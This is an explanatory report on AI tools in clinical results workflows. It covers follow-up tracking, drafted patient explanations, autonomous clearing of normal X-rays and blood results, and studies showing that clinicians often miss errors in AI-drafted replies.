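The chart is useful for telling new findings from old ones. *Automating the Management of Extraspinal Findings in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Spine Studies* tested an LLM on spine scan reports that mentioned something outside the spine, such as a kidney mass, and also gave it information from the patient's record. Of 401 such findings in 395 patients, the LLM detected 99.8%, chose the right specialty for referral in 96.3%, and correctly judged whether the finding was new in 98.5%. It did better than experienced human readers and took five seconds per report.

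These figures are excellent, and few other studies have tested full routing, which includes choosing the specialty. The test was retrospective, though, so no patient's care depended on it. The LLM also caught every urgent finding, but there were only 12. A tool that misses one urgent finding in five would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12.

### From a finding to the next scan

Many radiology reports end with advice such as "repeat CT in six months". This advice is easily overlooked because the patient isn't ill and nothing has to happen this week. Software can help by extracting the radiologist's recommendation or, in a much bigger step, by making its own.

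*Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) compared LLMs with older methods for extraction, using the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.832, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, scored 0.828. Logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method, scored 0.776. The human annotators scored 0.846 against one another, so the LLMs were close to the highest score that this reference standard could meaningfully measure. A hospital with little money could reasonably start with logistic regression.

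Even perfect extraction passes on whatever the radiologist wrote, and radiologists differ a great deal. Kaya, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, cite an analysis that found a nearly sevenfold difference between radiologists in how likely they were to recommend more imaging, after adjusting for the patient and the type of scan. They therefore tested whether an LLM could make the recommendation. GPT-4o and two radiologists each read 100 reports from two German hospitals, mostly about cancer, and specified the next scan and its timing. Two senior radiologists then rated the answers against clinical guidelines without knowing who or what had produced them:

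| Rating | GPT-4o | Resident, 5 years' experience | Board-certified radiologist, 8 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exactly right | 57% | 46% | 59% |
| Timing partly right, no likely harm | 39% | 29% | 31% |
| Timing wrong, potentially harmful | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| Covered every finding that needed follow-up | 92% | 91% | 80% |

The headline figure of 96% adds the first two rows together. That is fair for judging whether patients would come to harm, but a booking system needs a date, and GPT-4o's timing was exactly right only slightly more than half the time. For head and neck scans, it was exactly right in 8 of 25 cases, compared with 16 for the resident. GPT-4o's timing was harmful 4% of the time and the board-certified radiologist's 10%, but this difference could be due to chance.

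Kaya and colleagues chose 25 reports from each of four body regions, so the sample doesn't reflect a normal day's work. The radiologists also had to answer from the text alone. Still, the human error rates in the table suggest that a draft recommendation from an LLM, with the guideline beside it for a radiologist to check, could prevent some mistakes even if its dates often need adjusting.

### Programmes that track incidental findings

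A CT scan after a car crash may show a small spot on the patient's lung, called a nodule. This is an incidental finding, because nobody was looking for it. Aunger, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, note that up to 35% of people who have a CT scan have nodules and that 3% to 5% of nodules are cancerous. They also cite reviews in which as few as 29% to 39% of patients received the follow-up that guidelines recommend.

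Preventing missed follow-up takes more than flagging the report. Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, has run an AI system for lung and adrenal findings since December 2020. Within three minutes of a radiologist signing a report, the system checks it for a follow-up recommendation and alerts the doctor who ordered the scan, according to Radiology Business. It screened more than 570,000 imaging studies in 13 months. Northwestern Medicine's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Solve One of Health Care's Most Enduring Problems* explains that the system sends another alert if nobody schedules the follow-up. This is closed-loop tracking, which means following a result until the chart shows that the needed action was taken. The system also has safety nets to make sure the patient knows about the finding, according to Mozzi Lab, a page by its developers.

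The radiologist doesn't have to do anything extra, which is an advantage over the older arrangement in the Houston study, where an alert went out only if the radiologist remembered to add a code. Trinity Health in Michigan also relies on tools in the radiologist's dictation software to flag findings for its tracking programme. According to *The FIND Program*, the hospital started an earlier version after finding 14 patients in one year whose lung cancer had reached an advanced stage because nobody had followed up a nodule. The paper reports that most of the hospital's lung cancer patients are now diagnosed at stage I or II. Trinity started its lung cancer screening programme at the same time as that earlier version, so the improvement can't all be credited to tracking.

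Assuta Medical Centers in Israel sends flagged reports to a cancer specialist, whereas its ordinary route left the referral to the patient's community doctor. The software, which doesn't use an LLM, flags reports that contain both a phrase suggesting a suspicious nodule and a phrase recommending further tests. The specialist then looks at the images and presents the patient to a weekly meeting of lung specialists, while a nurse keeps in touch with the patient and the referring doctor.

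Tamam Shenholz, Hod and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program*, compared 100 lung cancer patients who came through the programme with 100 who came by the ordinary route. At diagnosis, 48% of the programme group had stage I cancer, against 27% of the others. Stage I is often curable by surgery, so this could be a major benefit. The average time from first scan to any treatment was about the same (2.1 months against 2.6), although drug treatment and radiotherapy started sooner in the programme group. Survival did not differ significantly, but median follow-up in the programme group was only 6.8 months, far too short to expect a difference.

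It is hard to know how much of the difference in stage came from the programme. The programme began in January 2022, but the study covers diagnoses from 2019 to 2022, so some of the comparison patients must have been diagnosed while Covid was disrupting care. The programme also searches for small spots that nobody was worried about, and cancers found that way tend to be early whoever finds them. Either group could include patients who had symptoms when they were first scanned, and having more of them on the ordinary route would produce the same pattern. The comparison also covers only cancer patients, so it leaves out people who had scans and biopsies for a harmless nodule.

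Most of the research on these programmes has similar weaknesses. Aunger and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of ways to improve nodule follow-up, nearly all from the United States. Every study reported success, which is a reason for some suspicion. Of the 21 non-randomised studies they assessed for bias, 20 were at serious or critical risk. They concluded that tracking systems seemed most effective, probably because these systems cover more of the path from scan to follow-up. The seven studies of software that reads reports focused on developing the algorithms, so they provide little evidence about whether patients got their follow-up scans.

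In one of the tracking studies, proper follow-up rose from 65% to 84% after a hospital introduced a reporting template and let clinicians choose a follow-up plan with one click. The hospital also employed the equivalent of three full-time staff to make sure the plans were carried out. An AI system could replace the template, but staff would still have to phone patients who missed their appointments.

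### Drafting a comment for the patient

The last step is to tell the patient. This has become more urgent in the United States because patients can now see most results as soon as they are ready, often before a clinician has commented. Stanford built a tool that drafts a comment when a clinician opens a laboratory, imaging or pathology result. The clinician can edit the draft, send it or ignore it.

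Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, report on a primary care pilot of a tool that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft these explanations. The pilot ran from January to March 2025. Of the 244 clinicians who tried the tool, 93 answered the survey; 72% of them found it useful for laboratory results, 63% found it useful for imaging, and 71% said it made them more efficient. Their median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result, but answers ranged from five minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

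These findings are all opinions, and 151 users did not give theirs. Clinicians who tried the tool once and disliked it had little reason to fill in a survey. The researchers did not measure time or the number of messages, or check the drafts for accuracy. The written comments suggest that accuracy should be checked. Of 16 remarks on accuracy, 13 were negative, including all three about laboratory results, one of which said that the tool skipped important tests. Clinicians also asked for drafts that took account of recent visit notes. Without those notes, the tool could easily draft the same message for Mr Osei and Mr Bell.

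LLMs may skip abnormal results partly because of how they are trained. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* tested LLMs that draft a pathologist's comments on a specialised test of blood and bone marrow cells. One version commented on a smaller share of the abnormal results than the pathologist did, while another version of the same model matched the pathologist.

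Memorial Hermann, a hospital group in Houston, has published more impressive figures for Art, a similar tool from Epic. In a press release, Memorial Hermann (2026) says that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when the clinician had started from Art's draft. It also reports that Art saves nine seconds per comment and has helped to write more than 55,000 messages. If each of those saved nine seconds, the total would be about 140 hours across the organisation. Nine seconds is far less than the minute Stanford's clinicians thought they were saving, although the tools are different and Memorial Hermann doesn't explain how it measured the time.

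The 32% is a hospital's own claim about a product it uses, and the press release quotes a director at Epic. The release gives no message counts and describes no control group. Clinicians choose when to start from a draft, and if they do so mainly for simple results, those patients would have asked fewer questions anyway. A fair comparison would randomly choose which results, or which clinicians, get drafts. In Stanford's survey, the only comment on this came from a clinician who used the tool less because patients replied to its explanations with more questions.

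Patients send fewer messages when an explanation is clear, but also when it is wrongly reassuring, so a drop in messages is not always a good sign. If Mr Bell reads that his haemoglobin is "slightly low, which is common at your age", he may not mention the black stools again.

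## Can normal results be cleared without a clinician reading them?

Many of the results that clinicians read need no action, so AI could save a lot of time by dealing with the normal ones. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a faint lung tumour and the AI calls it normal. What happens next depends on how the hospital uses the AI:

| Arrangement | What the radiologist reads | What happens to the tumour |
|---|---|---|
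| Reordering | Everything, starting with the most suspicious X-rays | The radiologist finds it later than they might have |
| Quick reading | Everything, but with less time for X-rays marked normal | The radiologist may find it, or may trust the label |
| Clearing | Only the X-rays that the AI has not cleared | Nobody looks for it until the patient comes back |

A false alarm usually costs much less, because the radiologist reads a normal X-ray that they would have read anyway.

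Reordering is the safest of these arrangements, but it may not help patients much. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on X-rays requested by GPs. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS hospitals, and 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer, according to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from UCLH BRC, a London research centre. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Woznitza blames the steps after the X-ray report, such as getting a CT appointment, which the AI did not speed up.

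*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a clinic in Singapore where the patient's own doctor can look at an X-ray that the AI has marked normal and act on it straight away. A radiologist still reports every X-ray, normally by the next day, so a missed tumour should be found quickly.

In breast screening, radiologists have found cancers in examinations that AI tagged as normal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in the group where radiologists used it. The radiologists still referred 8,032 of these for further discussion, and 20 of the women had cancer. If nobody had read the tagged examinations, those 20 cancers would have gone undetected at that visit.

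### Setting the threshold

An AI system for chest X-rays typically gives each image a score for how likely it is to be abnormal. Before a hospital can clear any X-rays, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score below which the hospital trusts the AI. One way to choose it is this:

1. Run the AI on a large set of X-rays that experts have already labelled.
2. Decide what share of the abnormal X-rays the hospital is willing to miss, for example 1%.
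3. Find the score that has 1% of the abnormal X-rays below it. This is the threshold.
4. Count the normal X-rays below the threshold. These are the ones radiologists would no longer have to read.

A lower threshold for flagging an X-ray as abnormal misses fewer abnormal X-rays but clears fewer normal ones. Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen measured this trade-off on X-rays from 1,961 patients. Two chest radiologists had labelled 730 of them "unremarkable", meaning normal or with only trivial abnormalities, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the AI could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of these, depending on the threshold. That is about 9% to 20% of all the X-rays, because most of the patients had something wrong. The AI's misses also tended to be more serious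 than the radiologists', so an AI that misses as many abnormal X-rays as a radiologist may still do more harm.

### Why NPV alone misleads

If 500 of 10,000 results need action, clearing 5,000 at random will miss about 250 of them, for a negative predictive value (NPV) of 95%. A tool that clears 5,000 and misses only five has an NPV of 99.9%. Random clearing misses 50 times as many, although the two percentages look similar. The difference is easier to see when NPV is expressed as misses per 1,000 cleared results, which is 50 for random clearing and one for the tool.

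Even this number means little without knowing how many results were abnormal to begin with. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The rates here follow from the review's counts, most of which Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct from published accuracy figures:

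| Source of the X-rays | Abnormal per 1,000 X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal per 1,000 cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 15 | 72% | 0.8 | 4% |
| General population, India | 3 | 99.8% | 1 | 33% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 110 | 43% | 7 | 3% |
| Hospital, Singapore | 607 | 29% | 50 | 2% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 719 | 9% | 77 | 1% |

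The Indian system has an NPV of 99.9%, the same as the good tool's in the example, but it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only three in 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, so clearing every X-ray unread would still have given an NPV of 99.7%.

The Danish test, an earlier one by Plesner's group, had the most misses per 1,000 X-rays cleared, although the AI missed only 1% of the abnormal X-rays. These misses were also mild. In a news release quoted by AuntMinnie, Plesner said that his group found no X-ray on which the AI had made a major mistake. "Abnormal" can include changes that need no treatment, and missing an old scar matters far less than missing a tumour. A hospital considering clearing X-rays this way therefore needs to know the number of serious misses per 1,000 cleared, and how often its radiologists miss the same kinds of finding.

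### A silent trial in five NHS hospitals

In a silent trial, an AI system runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't harm patients. The system has to handle the ordinary mix of patients and equipment rather than a hand-picked test set. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. The researchers ran a commercial product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, on 63,083 adult chest X-rays and compared its results with the radiologists' reports.

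The AI classified 12,422 X-rays (20%) as normal and the other 50,661 as abnormal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%, so it classified only about a third of the normal X-rays correctly. Its PPV was 57%, so roughly 22,000 of the X-rays it classified as abnormal were normal according to the reports. Radiologists would still have had to read all of those if the hospitals had used the AI to clear normal X-rays.

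The NPV of 94% probably makes the AI look less suitable for clearing normal X-rays than it was, because some reports had been mislabelled. The figure implies that about 750 X-rays the AI called normal had reports labelled abnormal. The researchers had used language-processing software to label the reports, and they found 412 errors. If these were all among the 750, as seems likely, about 340 real disagreements remained. Experts judged 31 of them to be clinically significant misses, mostly subtle lesions or ones that overlapped with other structures.

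Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, or 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. The relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared is five times as high, at 31 out of 12,422, or about 2.5 per 1,000. That would average about six patients per site each year across the five sites.

A radiologist had reported every one of these findings, so seeing them did not require AI. But the comparison can't reveal a tumour that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Storey and colleagues are cautious about how to use the results. They suggest that nearly a fifth of X-rays could have lower priority for reporting, which would change the order in which X-rays are read rather than clear any of them unread.

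### Do radiologists miss more?

A rate of 2.5 serious misses per 1,000 would be easier to judge if anyone had measured how often radiologists make the same mistakes on similar X-rays. The available comparisons favour AI but are less fair than they look. In the Danish test, the AI detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% in the original radiology reports. In a British test that Vasilev and colleagues also reviewed, the AI missed 0.33% and the radiologists missed 13.5%.

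An AI with a cautious threshold misses few abnormal X-rays but calls many normal ones abnormal. In an American test, the AI had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 38%, compared with 48% and 96% for the radiologists. Radiologists may leave trivial findings out of a report on purpose, and a comparison that counts every abnormality treats these as misses. A fair comparison would count only findings that should have changed the patient's care.

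### Other tests of clearing

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a 2019 study in which a London group trained an AI on more than 470,000 chest X-rays. Only 73% of the X-rays the AI classified as normal were actually normal, so clearing them without a clinician reading them would have missed about 270 abnormal X-rays in every 1,000 cleared. The group proposed using the AI to reorder the reading queue and simulated this on past data.

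Newer products do much better. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a Birmingham study that tested ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, on 82,761 X-rays. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of them and disagreed with the clinicians' reports in 426 cases. Fifteen of these disagreements were clinically significant, or about 1.5 per 1,000 X-rays cleared. That rate is lower than in Storey's trial, but the two groups may have defined "clinically significant" differently. The Birmingham results also come from a conference talk, so they have had less scrutiny than a full paper would.

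In their review, Vasilev and colleagues emphasise their own Moscow study, which ran on live cases. The AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups and missed 290 abnormal ones, about 0.9 per 1,000 cleared. The researchers list no false alarms, which is hard to believe. It would mean that every X-ray the AI did not clear, about 45% of the total, was abnormal, yet they write that abnormalities usually appear in 1% to 20% of chest X-rays. Perhaps they checked only the cleared X-rays for errors. They rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low but conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use.

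Outside mass screening, AI tends to reduce the number of X-rays clinicians must read only modestly. It would have cleared 20% of X-rays in Storey's trial and about 12% in the Birmingham study. Outpatients are healthier on average, but the reduction may be no larger for them. Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload* reports on an American study of more than 14,000 outpatients, 71% of whom had nothing on their X-rays that needed action. The AI identified 29% of those, or about a fifth of all the outpatients.

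Reading time may fall by less than these percentages suggest, because the clearest normal X-rays are probably the quickest to read. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists would be left with the hardest cases. This could tire them and, over time, make them less sure of what a normal X-ray looks like. Trainees would see fewer normal X-rays too.

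### Products on sale

Oxipit's ChestLink has been certified in Europe since 2022 to clear normal chest X-rays. Sectra, a supplier of medical imaging software, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, *Oxipit*). Sectra's current product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes automatic reports on normal X-rays "without a radiologist read".

Hospitals introduce clearing without a clinician in stages. According to Oxipit, a new customer first runs ChestLink on its past X-rays, possibly a couple of years' worth, to see what share the software can clear with high certainty. Sectra then recommends fully autonomous clearing for sites that already use a semi-autonomous version. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad.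 This setting is favourable because most of these people are healthy and have no symptoms.

In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, obtained European certification for software that clears mammograms on its own. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and that Vara estimates about 97% are normal. At least one radiologist will still read each mammogram that the AI does not clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara sets a separate threshold for each site and monitors changes in the mammography equipment because they can shift the AI's scores.

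UK hospitals can't currently use these products to clear X-rays. Nash and colleagues explain that British radiation rules require a human to sign off the report. They also note that there is no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. An X-ray that is normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy 25-year-old, and two products with different definitions could clear different patients.

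### Filing normal blood results in general practice

British GP practices already clear some blood results. The software mostly follows fixed rules and doesn't need a language model or any other kind of machine learning. One widely used version is part of SystmOne, an EHR made by the company TPP. TPP's *SystmOne Result Auto filing* (2024) explains how it works:

1. The practice writes rules for results that it is happy to file and puts them in order. A rule can apply only to reports that the laboratory has marked as normal, abnormal or unknown.
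2. When a report arrives, the software checks it against the first rule. If the report meets the conditions, the software gives it the review status that the practice has chosen and stops.
3. If it doesn't, the software tries the next rule, and so on.
4. If no rule fits, the report stays as it was, for a clinician to deal with.

The order of the filing rules matters. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, has different acceptable values for people with and without diabetes, and TPP says practices can set separate rules for the two groups. But if a general HbA1c rule comes first and doesn't exclude people with diabetes, the software will file their results before it reaches the rule meant for them.

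Ardens, which supplies ready-made rules for SystmOne, distinguishes auto-filing from auto-review. Auto-filing saves a result in the record but leaves it in the inbox for a clinician, and only auto-review clears it.

MyBotGP, a separate product, works with several EHRs. Its price list, MyBotGP (2025), describes checks that a practice can set up, including a minimum and maximum for each test, separate ranges for men and women, the patient's history, previous results, and words that must or must not appear in the report. A practice could, for example, set the software to file a haemoglobin result only if it is between 130 and 170, the patient isn't having cancer treatment, and the report doesn't contain the word "refer". DigitalHealth.London's *JifJaff MyBotGP* adds that the product can also text the patient.

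This is probably the system that Stephen Rhodes's practice calls MY bot. The practice said the bot would have missed his unflagged result. A rule that checked the NT-proBNP value itself against a maximum of 400 should have left the result for a clinician to read, so the protection seems to depend on how each practice sets its rules.

### Gaps in the rules

Rules can also be in use for some time before anyone notices a gap in them. Welby Innovate's *January 2026 Development Of Pathology AutoReview Rules* (2026) reports that the supplier stopped its SystmOne rules from filing any HbA1c below 20 and gave practices a search to find patients whose low results the software had already cleared. The supplier expected most practices to find fewer than ten such patients. Doctors usually worry about high HbA1c, but a very low value can mean that red blood cells are breaking down early.

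The other change concerned creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The rules already blocked filing if the laboratory warned of sudden kidney injury or if estimated kidney function was below 30. They also blocked it if estimated function was between 30 and 75 and had dropped by more than 10% from its highest value in the past 18 months. A practice pointed out that creatinine could rise sharply while estimated kidney function stayed normal. For example, a young woman's creatinine could go from 50 to 80, both ordinary values, and leave her estimated function above 75. If the laboratory didn't warn about the rise, the old rules could have filed the result as normal. Welby Innovate added an exclusion for such cases.

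The company deserves credit for publishing these changes, and other suppliers' rules may well have similar gaps. Some practices file more than just normal results. TPP's *Smarter Automation in Pathology* describes one that also files selected abnormal results within set limits, so choosing those limits is a clinical decision about every future patient.

### Has anyone checked whether filing is safe?

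No independent study appears to have counted how many results this software files wrongly. Suppliers and practices mostly report time savings. In an account published by HTN (2025), a health technology news site, Elm Tree Medical Centre says filing a result used to take more than 85 seconds and now takes less than 22. The practice receives about 200 blood results a day, so this would save about three and a half hours daily. Its own team checks the protocols. Given the 22 seconds, a person probably still handles each result, in which case the process is closer to quick reading than to clearing results unread.

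DigitalHealth.London claims on its MyBotGP page that automation frees up to 49 days a year for each clinician. It also says there that GPs spend almost 441 hours a year reviewing results, which is 49 nine-hour days. The claimed saving therefore seems to be based on the software taking over all of this work, including the abnormal results. In the audit by Watson and colleagues, only about a quarter of patients had every result within range.

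One Care, an organisation that supports GP practices around Bristol, ran a nine-month pilot of a similar product with 13 practices. It promised a full evaluation in spring 2025, but no results seem to be public. Health Innovation Network's *Primary Care AI and Automation Grants Scheme Pilot Summary Report* (2024) covers a London scheme, but it was published by the scheme's organisers and is not an academic evaluation.

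A silent trial would be fairly easy to run. For three months, the software could record which results it would have filed while clinicians handled all of them as usual. GPs who did not know what the software had chosen could then review a sample of those results and count how many needed action and how many of those the original clinician had missed. This would give the number of serious misses per 1,000 results for both the software and the clinicians.

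### When a normal result still needs action

Software that read every result correctly would still wrongly clear some, because some patients with normal results need follow-up. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. A normal chest X-ray doesn't explain these symptoms, and the patient may still need a CT scan. The patient could come to harm if told "normal, no action needed", even if the AI read the X-ray correctly.

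Treatment can also change what a normal value means. An 82-year-old man with diabetes may be taking a drug that can push blood sugar dangerously low. If his HbA1c falls from 58 to 40, his GP may need to reduce the dose, even though 40 is normal in someone without diabetes. Similarly, a man whose prostate was removed because of cancer should have a PSA close to zero. Most laboratories will report a PSA of 1 as within the normal range, but for him it probably means that the cancer has returned.

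A practice can write exclusions for these two men if their records list the diabetes drug and the operation. The smoker is harder to protect, because his symptoms may appear only in the X-ray request or in a note from the appointment. An LLM could look for them there, but then whether a clinician ever sees the result would depend on the LLM's chart review, with all the errors that involves.

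## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Whatever the AI does not clear still goes to a clinician, and hospitals count on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes. One of the most direct tests of whether they do involves AI-drafted replies to the messages American patients send their doctors through online portals. By 2025 more than 100 health systems were using AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One common use is to draft a reply that the clinician can edit, send or discard.

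### Four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Their paper, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, came out in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies until they were ready to "send". Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

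- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice on Covid vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days or even hours.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts, and that one physician out of 20 corrected all four drafts. According to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error in each draft. Only five picked up the ketoacidosis.

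Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45% of the total) sent each of the four faulty drafts unchanged, but 13 to 15 in all left the error in. At least four physicians per draft therefore edited the text and still missed the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of a careful review would be wrong in these cases.

Nineteen of the 20 physicians sent at least one faulty reply. But in a survey after the task, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% thought they were safe to use.

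The two-thirds figure can't be assumed to hold in a real clinic. The study had 20 participants from one hospital system, and they knew that no patient was waiting for an answer. Everyone worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The task also differed from triaging test results, where a clinician may see the number itself next to the AI's suggestion.

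Clinicians also seem choosier about drafts in real use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which physicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. If both percentages refer to all drafts, physicians made few or no changes to about one in seven of the drafts they used. That is well below the 35% to 45% in the simulation, although a rewritten draft can still contain the original mistake.

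### Why a faulty draft is hard to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. In the invented case of Mrs Khan, cancelling the wrongly described scan would be a commission error, and not asking about the blood she had coughed up would be an omission error.

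According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey treats over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention. Someone with 60 items in an inbox has to skim some of them, and it is reasonable to skim the ones from a source that is usually right, so laziness is a poor explanation for over-reliance. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their study became less watchful as they went along because most of the drafts were fine.

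A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues built up that kind of trust on purpose. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and the radiologists' accuracy on those fell sharply:

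| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The ratings did not come from a real AI, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one.

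A related effect is anchoring, in which people who see a suggested answer first tend to adjust it instead of working out their own. Early evidence for this with LLMs came from *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, a 2024 study in Lancet Digital Health by Shan Chen and colleagues. Six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients, both by writing their own replies and by editing GPT-4 drafts. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that the doctors' own replies differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the edited replies. Hu and colleagues add that the drafts explained more than the doctors did but contained fewer direct instructions to act.

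The oncologists' edited replies may have been better in some ways, since an explanation that a busy doctor would have left out can be worth keeping. The worry is that the doctors also kept the LLM's judgement of how urgent the problem was. By the researchers' estimate, 58% of the drafts were safe and usable unedited, while 7.7% would have been unsafe. The errors came more often from misjudging the clinical picture and its urgency than from getting medical facts wrong. Two of Biro's four faulty drafts had the same kind of error.

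### Errors that leave nothing on the page

Missing facts are especially hard to spot in a chart summary, but in Biro's results for drafted replies, the physicians overlooked the misspelt medicine and the old vaccine advice about as often as the two missing warnings.

A likely reason is that the patient's message was shown with the draft, so a physician who read the message closely could see that the child was dangerously ill, whatever the draft left out. Someone reading a chart summary has to open the chart to see what is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which users deferred more to an algorithm as its output became harder to verify.

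Sometimes the draft lacks a question that the doctor should have asked. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages at Dartmouth, whose hospital system is largely rural. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small LLMs without special instructions did so in 2% of drafts. The LLMs offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The gap in symptom questions is large, though 36% may be higher than in everyday practice because some of the clinicians were guided by a list of themes that included such questions.

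Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she felt constantly sick. The AI's draft reply suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a reviewer looking for mistakes could have approved it.

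### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Randomised trials can measure the harm bad advice does, because researchers control which clinicians receive it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

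Three reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% when all the advice was correct and 73.3% when some of it was wrong, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases on which both groups received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

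These physicians had twelve minutes per case, far longer than most doctors spend on a message. They also had recent training and were free to ignore the AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't solve the problem. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with partly wrong advice than with no advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which were randomly assigned to take place with or without the assistant's suggestions on the screen. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6% of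 consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

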